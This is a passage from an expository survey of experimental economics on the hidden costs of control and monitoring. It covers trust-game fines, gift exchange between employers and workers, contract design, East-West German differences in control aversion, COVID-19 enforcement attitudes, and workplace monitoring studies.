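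Two thirds of senders imposed the fine, although those who did earned about a third less than those who did not. In Zurich, the principals who controlled their agents had badly underestimated what agents would give if left free. To find out whether senders were making a similar mistake, Fehr and Rockenbach ran the game again with 50 new pairs and showed the senders how earlier receivers had behaved with and without the fine. About two thirds still imposed it. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that many people want to punish cheats even when this costs them money. If so, telling employers about the hidden cost may not stop them from threatening their workers.

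### Chief executives and students in Costa Rica

Students may have little experience of managing people or trusting them with money, so Fehr and List ran the same game with chief executives. They recruited 76 heads of coffee mills, mostly at an industry conference in Costa Rica, and 126 students at the University of Costa Rica. Each unit was worth $2.00 to executives and $0.20 to students because executives have higher incomes. Executives earned about $65 on average and students about $5.65.

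The executives trusted more and were more trustworthy than the students, and they earned more of the money available in the game as a result. Both groups returned less when the sender threatened the fine. They returned significantly more when the sender could have threatened the fine but did not than when no fine was available. Fehr and List call this effect the "hidden returns" of incentives.

Despite this, only 40 percent of executives and 20 percent of students chose not to use the threat. Experience may have taught the executives some restraint, but most still used the threat, which was the less profitable choice. Differences in age, wealth or the money at stake could also explain the gap between the groups.

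### Fines that nobody chose

In these experiments, a receiver who faces a fine knows that her sender chose to threaten her, and she also faces different payoffs. Either could explain why she returns less. Houser and colleagues separated the two by letting chance impose the fine on some receivers.

In one version of their experiment, 149 pairs played by Fehr and Rockenbach's rules. In the other, with 117 pairs, the experimenters drew envelopes from a box in front of the receivers to decide which of them would face the fine. The senders did not learn that fines existed until the receivers had made their decisions, and the receivers knew this. A receiver who faced the fine therefore had no reason to blame her sender for it.

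Houser and colleagues focused on fair requests, defined as those for two thirds of the tripled amount or less. They found no significant difference between the version in which senders chose the fines and the version in which fines were imposed at random (p = 0.93), so they combined the two.

| Amount requested | Share returned with a fine | Share returned without a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $8 | 43.4% | 26.0% |
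| $8 or more | 22.0% | 29.5% |

For small requests, the $4 fine significantly raised the share returned. For larger requests, the average share was lower with the fine, but not significantly. Without a fine, receivers typically returned something, but less than the sender had asked for. With a fine, this became the least common choice. Most receivers who faced a small request returned the full amount requested, while the most common response to a large request was to return nothing.

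Houser and colleagues attribute this to a "cognitive shift". When there is no fine, a receiver asks herself what would be decent, and returning part of the money seems a reasonable compromise. When she faces a fine, she works out which choice costs her the least. That is never a partial return, because she would lose the money she returned and still pay the fine. In 1999, the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick similarly proposed that sanctions make people more likely to see a decision as a business matter than an ethical one.

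But the senders chose the size of their requests, so small and large requests may have gone to receivers in different circumstances. A sender who sent $1 could ask for at most $3, so many small requests must have come with small transfers. The comparison between receivers with and without a fine is more reliable in the version where chance determined who faced one.

### What this means for the hidden cost of control

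Fehr and Rockenbach's results and Fehr and List's both fit the idea that control does harm because it conveys distrust. Houser and colleagues' result counts against the explanations based on esteem, reciprocity or guilt, since receivers reacted the same way whether the threat of a fine came from their sender or from a randomly drawn envelope. It counts equally against the idea that agents reward restraint, because receivers whose sender had chosen not to threaten them behaved no differently from those who had escaped the fine by chance.

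The conflict with Fehr and Rockenbach is smaller than it looks. Their large effect came from fines combined with greedy requests, which Houser and colleagues mostly set aside. For fair requests, Fehr and Rockenbach found no significant effect of the fine either. Greed also mattered in the newer experiment. Receivers facing a random fine could blame the sender for his request but not for the fine, and they returned about 32 percent after a fair request but only about 12 percent after an unfair one.

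Houser and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the control game. In Amherst, the hidden cost was undetectable when a third party decided on the minimum. One possible reason for the difference is that a fine puts a price on keeping the money. A receiver facing a $4 fine can treat it as the price of returning nothing, whoever imposed it, whereas an agent facing a minimum of 10 points cannot pay to give less. None of the studies here tests this explanation by comparing fines and minimums in the same experiment, with and without the principal's choice.

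Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck had already found in 2001 that people can respond badly to penalties that no player has chosen. In their game, as Fehr and List describe it, the principal decides whether to enter a contract and the agent decides whether to honour it, while the experimenter sets the penalty for breaking it. The effect of legal enforcement was non-monotonic, so stronger enforcement did not always produce better behaviour. Frey and Jegen's model allows for this pattern, and Houser and colleagues' results resemble it. In Houser's experiment, a $4 fine worked when the sender wanted $3 back, but when the sender wanted $20, a receiver who returned nothing and paid the fine kept $16 more than one who complied.

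## Gift exchange: do generous wages buy effort?

A worker can repay trust with effort, much as a receiver in the trust game repays it with money, but her employer often cannot enforce that effort. Instead of restricting her or threatening a fine, he might therefore try what economists call gift exchange, paying her more than he has to in the hope that she works harder than she has to.

Akerlof (1982), in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, used gift exchange to explain involuntary unemployment. His example was a group of young women who recorded customers' payments for a company. They did more work than the company required, although most neither wanted nor expected promotion, and the company paid them more than they could have earned elsewhere. Akerlof argued that workers' effort depends on their shared norms about a fair day's work, and that a firm may pay above the market wage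 to influence those norms. If many firms do this, wages stay too high for everyone who wants a job to find one.

### A labour market in the laboratory

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, tested this in a market with more workers than jobs. Employers called out wages, and any worker could accept any offer. A worker who accepted then chose her effort *e*, from 0.1 to 1, and the employer had to pay her whatever she chose. The instructions called the players buyers and sellers and described effort as the quality of a good. At a wage of *w*, the two players earned

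employer: (126 − *w*)*e*

worker: *w* − 26 − *c(e)*

The 26 is a fixed cost of taking the job, and *c(e)* is the cost of effort. In a follow-up, Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, set that cost as follows:

| Effort | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
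| 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 18 |

A selfish worker chooses an effort of 0.1 whatever her wage. An employer who foresees this pays as little as he can. In the 1993 experiment, wages had to be multiples of five, so the lowest wage that left the worker better off than not taking a job was 30.

Suppose an employer offers 70 instead. His earnings now depend on how she responds.

| Wage | Effort | Employer earns | Worker earns |
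|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 4 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 44 |
| 70 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 43 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 28 | 38 |
| 70 | 1.0 | 56 | 26 |

If she does the minimum, he ends up 4 points worse off than if he had offered 30. If she raises her effort to 0.2, which costs her one point, he does better than if he had offered 30. At an effort of 0.5, he earns almost three times as much as at the selfish outcome, and she earns more than nine times as much.

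### What employers offered and workers gave

Employers in the 1993 experiment offered wages well above the market-clearing level, expecting good work in return, and on average they got it. But they might have paid generously out of kindness, or because they feared that workers would turn down an insulting wage, as people turn down low offers in the ultimatum game.

Fehr and colleagues designed the 1998 follow-up to separate these motives from the hope of better work. They divided 67 students at the University of Technology in Vienna into 27 employers and 40 workers. The students played eight rounds in which workers chose their effort and eight in which the experimenters fixed it. If employers paid well out of kindness or fear of refusal, they should have been about equally generous in both sets of rounds.

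Employers were far more generous when workers could respond by choosing their effort, which employers could not enforce. The average wage was 74, although the minimum was 30, and it gave workers 46 percent of the gain they shared with employers. When the experimenters fixed effort, so that higher wages could not raise it, the same employers gave workers only 14 percent.

Workers' effort rose with the wage. All ten workers who accepted less than 40 did the minimum, as did 16 of the 22 who accepted between 40 and 49. Across all sessions, a wage 10 points higher was associated with about 0.1 more effort on average, but workers differed widely. Wage and effort had at least a modest positive correlation for 28 of the 40 workers, little or no correlation for nine, and a negative correlation for three. The positive correlation was statistically significant for 13 workers, though many took too few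 jobs for a reliable test.

Generous wages usually left employers better off, but not in every session. In three of the four sessions, employers earned between 16 and 21 points per round on average, compared with 9.6 at the selfish outcome. In the other session they earned 8.4. Workers in that session wanted such high wages before making any extra effort that, by the researchers' estimates, even the most profitable high wage would have earned an employer only 6.5.

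### Whether the game made generosity too easy

The formula for the employer's earnings multiplies everything by effort, including the wage. Andreoni, in *Trust Games Part 2*, objects that a real employer's profit would be 126*e* − *w*, because he has to pay the full wage even if the work is poor. In the experiment, an employer who offered 70 and got minimum effort still earned 5.6 points. Under Andreoni's formula he would lose 57.4, and he would need an effort of about 0.56 to break even. Employers in the original game therefore risked little by making high offers.

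Fehr and colleagues had ruled out losses because people may behave quite differently when they could lose money, and they wanted to study reciprocity alone. That makes sense in an experiment about motives, but it makes the results a poor guide to whether a firm would profit from high wages.

Engelmann and Ortmann (2002), in *The Robustness of Laboratory Gift Exchange*, also point out that minimum effort was both the selfish choice and the lowest one allowed. A worker who was confused, bored or curious could therefore deviate only upwards, and her mistake would look like generosity. Random mistakes could inflate average effort, but they would not make effort rise with the wage, so they do not explain the main pattern.

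Charness, Frechette and Kagel (2001), in *How Robust is Laboratory Gift Exchange?*, found that the amount of gift exchange also depended surprisingly strongly on whether the instructions included a full table of payoffs. According to Andreoni's summary of their results, high wages became unprofitable with the table, and gift exchange faded as the game went on. Some workers in earlier experiments may not have realised how much their generosity was costing them.

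### Higher pay in real jobs

Choosing an effort level from a table takes a few seconds and isn't tiring. In *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) tested whether a gift would make people work harder at an actual job, and for how long. They hired students for one day, told them there would be no further work, and did not tell them they were in an experiment.

In the first job, students spent six hours entering book details into a university library's computer. Posters promised $12 an hour. Ten students received that, while nine learned on arrival that they would get $20. In the first 90 minutes, the better-paid students entered 51.7 books on average and the others 40.7, a difference of 27 percent. In each of the three later periods, the difference was not statistically significant.

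In the second job, 23 students went door to door collecting donations for a research centre on natural hazards. All had expected $10 an hour, but 13 received $20. Before lunch, the better-paid group collected $11.00 an hour and the other group $6.40. After lunch, the figures were $7.03 and $6.63. The lower-paid students kept up their pace, so ordinary tiredness does not explain why the better-paid ones slowed down.

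The extra work did not cover the extra pay in either job. For $120 in wages, the research centre could have bought six hours of work at $20 an hour, bringing in about $54, or twelve hours at $10, bringing in about $78. Gneezy and List suggest that people react warmly to a pleasant surprise and then get used to it. But some groups had only nine or ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that lasted all day.

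Constança Esteves-Sorenson tried to settle the conflicting evidence with a more carefully controlled experiment on data-entry workers. In 2018 she reported finding no support for the idea that workers repay higher wages with more effort.

### A thermos bottle and a folded banknote

The disappointing results all came from gifts of money. In *The Currency of Reciprocity* (2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2012), Kube, Maréchal and Puppe tried other gifts. They hired 139 people to catalogue books at a German university for three hours at 12 euros an hour. Some received only the agreed pay, while the others also received a surprise gift worth 7 euros, about a fifth of their wages. A program counted every character each person typed.

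| Gift | Workers | Output compared with no gift |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 34 | +5% |
| Wrapped thermos bottle | 15 | +25% |
| The same bottle with its price shown | 15 | +21% |
| A choice between cash and the bottle | 22 | +25% |
| Cash folded into the shape of a shirt | 18 | +30% |

The effect of plain cash could easily be due to chance. The bottle had a significant effect that stayed large for all three hours, and it raised output by more than it raised labor costs.

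The other versions rule out two simple explanations. Workers worked nearly as hard when they could see the bottle's price, so they had not simply overestimated its value. They also didn't especially want a bottle. When Kube and colleagues let workers choose between the bottle and cash, 18 of the 22 took the cash, yet on average this group typed as much as those who had received a bottle.

Workers seem to have responded to the trouble someone had taken over the gift. The folded banknote was the most direct test of this, since those workers received the same 7 euros as the cash group. The result suggests that people can respond strongly to a sign of goodwill even when it makes no difference to their earnings. If Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave more because the principal had left them free, they too were responding to a sign of goodwill.

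An employer would need to be careful in applying this, because wrapping bottles and folding banknotes takes staff time, which the comparison with wages leaves out. Three hours is also too short to tell whether the workers would have got used to the gift by the next day, and a second thermos bottle would not surprise them.

### Why unkind treatment often has a stronger effect

The same three economists tested cuts as well as raises in *Do wage cuts damage work morale?* (2013). They again hired people to catalogue books, this time with an expected wage of 15 euros an hour, then paid some of them 10 and others 20. The cut reduced output by more than 20 percent, and output stayed low. The equally large raise did not increase output.

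A further group, paid according to how much they entered, produced considerably more, so the other workers could have typed faster.

A more likely explanation is that people judge a wage against what they expected. Someone who expects 15 euros feels a cut to 10 as a loss, and most people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. A cut is also easier to interpret than a raise. An employer may raise pay for reasons other than kindness, but a worker who is paid less than promised is unlikely to see it as kind.

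Reciprocating a raise also takes more effort than punishing an employer, because a grateful worker has to work harder while a resentful one can work less. The control game has the same asymmetry, since agents who gave less when controlled kept more money for themselves.

The laboratory evidence needs the same caution. Engelmann and Ortmann designed a game in which a worker's pay rose with her effort up to a point, so even a selfish worker would do more than the minimum. She could therefore work either more or less than the selfish amount. In 13 sessions in Berlin and Zurich, they found little positive reciprocity but substantial negative reciprocity.

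But the payoffs let workers punish employers while losing little or nothing themselves. In the version where effort was less productive, a worker who had accepted a wage of 20 earned 22 points whether she chose an effort of 1.4 or 1.8, while her employer earned 46 points at 1.4 and 62 at 1.8. She could deprive him of 16 points without losing any herself. If she instead raised her effort from 1.8 to 2.0, she would give up one point to give him 8 more. Workers could therefore have punished more than they rewarded even if they were equally inclined to do both.

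Workers' responses to their colleagues' pay show a similar imbalance. Thöni (2009) reports three experiments in which one employer paid two workers. On average, workers who earned less than their colleague reduced their effort, but those who earned more did not increase theirs. Reactions varied widely between individuals. They depended more on the intentions behind the unequal pay than on the inequality itself, which resembles the difference in reactions to a minimum that the principal chose and one that the rules imposed.

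Resentment can also last longer than a short temporary job. Alexandre Mas studied New Jersey police officers whose pay disputes went to an arbitrator, who had to choose between the two sides' final offers. In 2006 he reported that officers made fewer arrests in the months after losing such a case than after winning one. These officers were experienced and held permanent posts.

Even so, unkindness does not always have a stronger effect than kindness. The thermos bottle raised output by about as much as the wage cut lowered it. In the Viennese market, generous wages doubled employers' earnings in some sessions. Fehr and Rockenbach's receivers rewarded senders who chose not to threaten a fine almost as much as they punished senders who threatened one. The imbalance is clearest for simple changes in pay, where workers soon see a raise as the normal wage but continue to see a cut as a broken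 promise.

### Trust, incentive and bonus contracts

So far the employer has had only one instrument at a time. In *Fairness and Contract Design*, published in 2007, Ernst Fehr, Alexander Klein and Klaus Schmidt let principals choose the kind of contract they offered. They compared three:

- A trust contract pays a fixed wage in advance and asks for a certain effort, which the principal cannot enforce.
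- An incentive contract adds a fine. The principal pays for a check that sometimes catches an agent who has done less than she agreed to.
- A bonus contract announces an extra payment for good work, but the principal decides afterwards whether to pay it.

Under the bonus contract, a selfish principal would never pay the bonus once the work was done, and a selfish agent, knowing this, would do the minimum.

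In the experiment, the bonus contract produced more effort and higher earnings than the incentive contract, and most principals who could choose between the two offered the bonus. The trust contract was less efficient than the incentive contract, and principals who had to choose between those two learned to prefer the incentive contract. Paying generously in advance and hoping for effort in return, as in Akerlof's gift exchange, therefore worked less well than threatening a fine.

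A hypothetical example shows why a voluntary bonus can succeed where a generous wage fails. Suppose good work costs the agent 20 points and earns the principal 100, and 40 percent of people are fair and the rest are selfish. A payment of 60 points would leave each side with 40 points.

If the principal pays the 60 in advance, only fair agents work, so he can expect 0.4 × 100 − 60 = −20 points. If he promises the 60 as a bonus, a selfish agent expects 40 percent of principals to pay it. She works because she can expect to gain 0.4 × 60 − 20 = 4 points. The same share of fair people now motivates selfish agents too, because the principal moves last.

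The bonus does not motivate everyone. An agent who strongly dislikes being worse off than others may refuse to take that risk, because if the principal breaks his promise, she loses 20 and he gains 100. The bonus contract also makes the agent rely on the principal's goodwill, whereas under the trust contract he relies on hers.

### Discretion for workers with a good record

Many firms, however, trust their workers and give them wide discretion in how they work. In *Screening, Competition, and Job Design*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt asked in 2012 when this is profitable. In their experiment, employers chose a wage, as principals had in Falk and Kosfeld's GE10 treatment, and also how much discretion to allow. Discretion made a worker's effort more productive but also let her shirk more.

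Some employers settled into what the researchers called a control strategy, limiting workers' discretion and paying little more than they had to. Others adopted a trust strategy, giving workers wide discretion and a substantial share of the gains. The control strategy prevailed when employers knew nothing about a worker's past, but the trust strategy became profitable when they could see how hard she had worked before. Competition made the trust strategy more common still, and both employers and workers earned more.

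In the original gift-exchange game, a worker with a wage of 70 saves 6 points by reducing her effort from 0.5 to the minimum, and in a single encounter she faces no penalty for doing so. Now suppose that her next employer, if he acts on her record, will offer her 70 if it is good and 30 if it is poor. Even if she plans to do the minimum in that job, the higher offer is worth 40 points to her, because she will earn 44 instead of 4. A purely selfish worker should therefore protect her record as long as she sees more than a 15 percent chance that her next employer will act on it.

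A record thus lets employers pick out people who work hard of their own accord, and it gives selfish workers a reason to imitate them. Selfish workers no longer have that reason in their last job, so a generous final offer is worthwhile only if some workers are genuinely fair.

High wages and discretion support each other in this arrangement. Screening without generous pay would not motivate selfish workers, because a worker who expects only 30 in her next job whatever she does gains nothing from a good record. An employer who pays generously without screening will also pay workers who take the money and give little effort in return. Employers who copy only one part of the trust strategy may therefore conclude that trust does not work.

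This result has held up better than Falk and Kosfeld's. In a 2016 project, Colin Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate one central finding from each of 18 laboratory experiments in economics. This was one of the 11 they confirmed with a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

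## Differences between countries and institutions

Students in Jena reacted less to control than students in Zurich, and some people attributed this to Jena's communist past. The city belonged to East Germany until 1990, and people who grew up with informers and travel bans, or whose parents did, might not take offence at a small restriction in a game. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner replied in 2012 that Trento does not fit this explanation. Trento scores higher on self-expression (roughly, how much people value individual freedom and a say in public life), yet its students were even less control-averse than those in Jena.

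Samples of students from single cities can't settle this dispute. With a minimum of 10, the share of agents who gave less under control differed much more between the two Jena groups than between the mixed Jena group and Trento. Recruiting more students in Jena would make the estimates for Jena more precise, but the comparison would still be between one East German city and one Swiss city, which differ in far more than their political past.

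Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, cite research on cheating as a warning. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that East Berliners cheated more than West Berliners, but found no significant difference between East and West Germans from two other cities.

The Jena students were also rather young for the explanation. Someone who was 22 in 2007 had been four when the Berlin Wall fell.

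### Older and younger Germans

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer looked for people who had lived under the East German regime themselves. In February 2011 they ran an online experiment with 721 working people, almost all of them university graduates, from both parts of Germany. Their main analysis covers participants who had spent their childhood and adult life in only one part, including 99 agents from the East and 172 from the West. The instructions did not mention East or West, and everyone read the same German text, so translation could not affect the comparison.

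The agent chose an effort from 1 to 10. The principal could leave her free or impose a minimum of 2 or 3. At an effort of 1, she kept 99 points and he got 1. Raising her effort to 3 lowered her payoff by 3 points and raised his by 28, and at 7 both had 75. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer made small favours require so little sacrifice so that even agents with little goodwill would offer some effort they could withdraw under control. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and agents answered by the strategy method.

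| Group | Agents | Free | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 | Change after removing the disciplining effect (minimum of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older East Germans | 47 | 3.58 | 4.10 | 4.50 | +0.07 |
| Older West Germans | 73 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.79 | −0.82 |
| Younger East Germans | 52 | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.63 | −0.44 |
| Younger West Germans | 99 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.57 | −0.47 |

"Older" means born before 1980, and a negative figure in the last column is a hidden cost. Older West Germans had a large hidden cost, while older East Germans had none, a significant difference (p = 0.002). The two younger groups were almost identical (p = 0.93).

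The efforts of agents who were not controlled did not differ significantly between East and West. Older East Germans could therefore have reduced their effort by about as much as older West Germans, but fewer of them did. In most rounds, 33 percent of older West Germans reduced their effort when controlled, compared with 12 percent of older East Germans. Those who reacted did so about equally strongly in both groups.

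In a second online experiment, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer compared students in eastern and western German cities. They paired Jena with Heidelberg and Magdeburg with Oldenburg because the cities in each pair were similar in size and prosperity. Control aversion was slightly stronger in the western cities, Heidelberg and Oldenburg, but the difference was never significant. East Germany's past is therefore a poor explanation for the behaviour of Jena's students. Tolerance of control also could not explain why the first group of Jena students had given less than Zurich's students even when they were not controlled.

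The result for older Germans rests on few people. By the tenth round, only 25 of the 47 older East German agents were still in the analysis, partly because it excluded anyone whose partner had dropped out and been replaced by an artificial one. The payment was also unusual, because four participants chosen by lottery received an average of 376 euros and the rest received nothing. In the student experiment, however, agents reacted to control similarly whether the researchers paid everyone or only a few.

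The setting of an experiment can matter more than the method of payment. *Social Distance and Control Aversion* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2015) reports an experiment with students from a single pool. Those who played in a laboratory gave more when they were not controlled, and were more control-averse, than those who played online. Results from two countries could therefore differ without any cultural difference if participants played online in one country and in a laboratory in the other.

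### Did the regime cause the difference?

In 2020 Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer treated the division of Germany as a natural experiment that had assigned similar people to two regimes more or less at random. Schmelz, Bowles and Ziegelmeyer (2023), in *Institutions affect preferences*, reanalysed the same data without relying on this assumption. Sascha Becker and colleagues had shown that the East already differed from the West before communist rule; for example, fewer people there were self-employed. One in five East Germans had left for the West by 1961, and those who left were more educated and more often self-employed than those who stayed. People who dislike taking orders may well have been more likely to leave, which would make the East look more tolerant of control even if the regime had changed nobody's attitude.

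Schmelz and colleagues compared older with younger East Germans and used West Germans to check for an effect of age. They classified 13 percent of the older East Germans as control-averse, compared with 30 percent of the younger ones. In the West, the older group was more control-averse than the younger one, so ageing alone would not explain the pattern in the East.

In the table, older East Germans reacted to a minimum of 3 about half an effort level less strongly than younger East Germans, while older West Germans reacted about a third of a level more strongly than younger West Germans. Together, these differences give a rough estimate of nearly 0.9 of a level for the effect of the regime. Judging by the standard errors published in 2020, the difference within the East could be due to chance, but the combined figure probably is not. The combined figure depends, however, on the assumption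 that East Germans, too, would have become more control-averse with age if they had lived in a liberal country.

Studying graduates may also have exaggerated the effect. East Germany refused university places to people who did not conform politically, so its older graduates may have been unusually willing to accept control. This can apply to only some of the older group, since the group's average age was about 20 in 1990 and many would have entered university after the rule ended.

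Schmelz and colleagues suggest several ways in which a regime could change how people feel about control. Schools may teach obedience deliberately, as East German schools did when they discussed pupils' performance at their parents' workplaces. People may get used to control. They may also hide their dislike of it, which makes the dislike look rarer than it is, so young people who copy common attitudes do not pick it up. The experiment cannot separate these processes. The 19 older agents who had moved between East and West reacted like people from the part where they grew up, but a group that small is weak evidence.

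### Enforced and voluntary COVID-19 measures

A much larger comparison measured attitudes instead of behaviour. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in spring 2020 about a contact-tracing app, vaccination, masks, and limits on contact and travel. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they would agree to follow each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and how far if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

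Enforcement reduced support most for the app. The share of people who fully agreed to use it fell from 36 percent when it was recommended to 18 percent when it was compulsory, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 percent. The share of respondents who were control-averse, meaning that they agreed less under enforcement, ranged from 25 percent for travel limits to 40 percent for the app. For travel limits and masks, about as many people agreed more under enforcement as agreed less. Only 7 percent were control-averse on all five measures, so most people's reaction depended on what the government wanted to enforce.

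East Germans born before 1970 were less control-averse than West Germans of the same age group on every measure except masks. The difference was small, between 13 and 16 percent of a standard deviation. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen West German from this age group would be more control-averse than a randomly chosen East German about 54 percent of the time. Schmelz points out that East Germans had lived with compulsory vaccination and limits on movement but not with compulsory masks, so the exception for masks fits the idea that people come to tolerate the controls they are used to.

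The difference had disappeared among experiment participants born in the 1980s, but among younger survey respondents it was only smaller. Schmelz estimates that at the rate seen in the survey, it would take three generations to vanish.

Schmelz deliberately asked about agreement rather than compliance, because people may obey a rule they resent. Her figures therefore leave out the disciplining effect. She cites another German survey in which the vast majority said they would comply with compulsory masks. She also checks one answer against behaviour. In her survey, 36 percent had fully agreed to use the app. Within six weeks of its launch as a voluntary measure, people had downloaded it about 16.4 million times, equal to 37 percent of the phones that could run it. Germany never made the app compulsory, so nobody could check the answers about enforcement this way.

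### Trust in the government and trust in other people

In the survey, respondents who distrusted the German government were more control-averse on all five measures. For contact limits, travel limits and masks, respondents who were one standard deviation more distrustful were 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations more control-averse, about the same as the difference between older East and West Germans. Two countries could therefore differ in control aversion because one is currently better governed, even if people in both cultures feel the same about control in general.

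Trust in other people had the opposite effect. Respondents who believed that most people can be trusted were more control-averse. The same pattern appeared in Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's game, where agents who expected a stranger to pay back a 10-euro loan reacted more strongly to the higher minimum. People who think well of others may see less need for control and so take it as an insult more readily. A single national figure for "trust" could combine the two kinds of trust and so fail to predict how people will react to control.

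On this basis, Schmelz suggests that enforcement might meet less resistance in South Korea, where trust in government is high, than in Colombia, where it is low, and that governments in Denmark and Norway should worry about it because people there trust one another. These are guesses, since all her respondents lived in Germany, and a pattern among individuals in one country may not hold between countries.

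Trust in a government also depends on its actions. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* warns that a government may lose trust if it imposes a vaccine mandate after promising not to, but may also need a mandate to keep the trust of the vaccinated majority. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* adds that enforcement signals a hierarchy, while a recommendation treats citizens as members of a community. Both arguments concern rules that apply to everyone, and agents in the laboratory reacted less to such rules than to a principal's personal decision.

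### Comparisons across many countries

So far, few studies directly compare control aversion between countries, and most of those that do compare one group of students with another. A convincing test would need several cities in each country, similar participants, stakes of similar local value and carefully translated instructions. Larger international studies measure things other than control aversion.

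The closest study is Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, which measured how much people value making their own choice when it brings them no practical advantage, using large samples of the general population in nine countries. Many people did value it, but countries differed starkly. The differences seemed to follow "power distance", the degree to which people accept that some have power over others, and not individualism. This fits poorly with the expectation that individualist societies are the most control-averse, though nine countries are very few for such a correlation. Valuing a choice also doesn't mean punishing whoever removes it. In *Freedom counts* (2025), an overwhelming majority of 4,902 participants in ten countries valued freedom of choice for its own sake, but they judged sets of options as spectators, and nobody restricted them.

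The Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measures trust and reciprocity mainly through what people say about themselves, such as how willing they are to return a favour or punish unfair treatment. Their answers varied more within countries than between them, so nationality is a poor guide to how someone will repay kind or unkind treatment. The survey did not measure how people react to having a minimum imposed on them.

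Johnson and Mislin found in their meta-analysis of trust games that senders in Africa sent less than senders in North America, even after allowing for differences in procedure. This is a difference in trust among senders, who take the risk. It does not show that receivers in Africa were less trustworthy, let alone that they would react differently to control.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared punishment among students in 16 cities in 2008. Students in groups of four could pay into a common fund that benefited everyone, and each member could then pay to fine the others. In every city people fined those who had contributed little. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, many also fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which was rare in Boston. This antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation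 were weak. The experiment shows that the same power to punish can support cooperation in one city and undermine it in another. It did not measure control aversion, because the fines came from other group members rather than a principal.

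## Monitoring and restriction in real work

The comparisons between countries rest on games and surveys, which leave out much of what happens in a job. Over time, a worker learns how often her employer checks her work and what he does when he finds a fault, and she can leave if she dislikes the checks. Few employers can make bad work impossible the way the minimum transfer did in Falk and Kosfeld's game. Most monitor instead, inspecting some of the work and penalising the faults they find.

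A job also involves several duties, and an employer rarely sees them all. In the control game, a resentful agent can only reduce the one amount that the principal receives. At work, by contrast, a resentful employee can keep up the duties her employer checks and neglect the others, so his figures may show the disciplining effect of control but not its hidden cost.

Records from ordinary firms can't show whether monitoring makes people work less. In Barkema's study, Dutch managers worked shorter hours when their chief executive supervised them closely, but he may have supervised them closely because they were already working less. Researchers have therefore varied the monitoring themselves, often among workers who did not know they were in an experiment.

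### Checking workers more or less often

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a firm monitored its call-centre employees. They were testing the "rational cheater" model, in which an employee shirks whenever she expects to gain more than she risks. A significant fraction of the employees shirked more when checks became rarer, as the model predicts, but many did not. According to Dickinson and Villeval's summary of the results, employees who thought their employer was fair did not respond to the change in monitoring.

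An employer with both kinds of worker faces the same trade-off as a principal in the control game. But the experiment does not show that fair treatment made people honest, because Nagin and colleagues could vary only the checks, not the employees' opinions of their employer. Honest people may judge employers more kindly.

Boly (2010), in *On the incentive effects of monitoring*, suspected that many laboratory experiments had used the wrong kind of task, because participants who only pick a number may have no interest in the work for monitoring to destroy. He gave people a real task, both in a laboratory in Montreal and in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the participants did not know they were in an experiment. The two forms of monitoring he tried both raised effort significantly in both places, while a higher wage had no effect in either. A real task is therefore not enough to make monitoring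 backfire. These are averages, so some workers may have reduced their effort while others increased theirs by more.

Managers may know which of their workers need checking. In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, de Rochambeau offered Liberian trucking companies free GPS trackers for randomly selected trucks. Average speeds rose by 58 percent on the trucks that received a tracker, without more accidents or higher maintenance costs. Yet managers refused the tracker for 35 percent of the selected trucks. Her explanation, as summarised by PEDL, a research programme on private firms in low-income countries, is that a driver who works hard without a tracker shows his manager that he doesn't need one. With a tracker he can no longer show this, so he may stop trying as hard.

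The 58 percent figure applies only to trucks whose managers accepted the device. If managers accepted the device mainly for drivers they distrusted, the figure does not show how the other drivers, who have the most goodwill to lose, would have reacted. Managers may have refused for other reasons, such as not wanting a record of where their trucks had been.

Dickinson and Villeval's laboratory experiment suggests that a principal can also monitor too much. Principals could set the probability of an audit at up to 20 percent for free, but 50 percent cost them 15 points, 80 percent cost 50, and certainty cost 84. Monitoring above 50 percent could not get more work out of a selfish agent, and crowding out appeared only above that level, mainly in personal relationships. A principal who went from 50 to 80 percent therefore paid 35 more points and risked getting less work from an agent he knew.

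In the version of the experiment without crowding out, the principal received a flat 180 points minus whatever he spent on monitoring, so he did not profit from the agent's output. Dickinson and Villeval had expected agents in that version to see monitoring as enforcing a norm against shirking, not as greed. Similarly, a worker might mind a safety inspector less than an owner who counts the worker's breaks.

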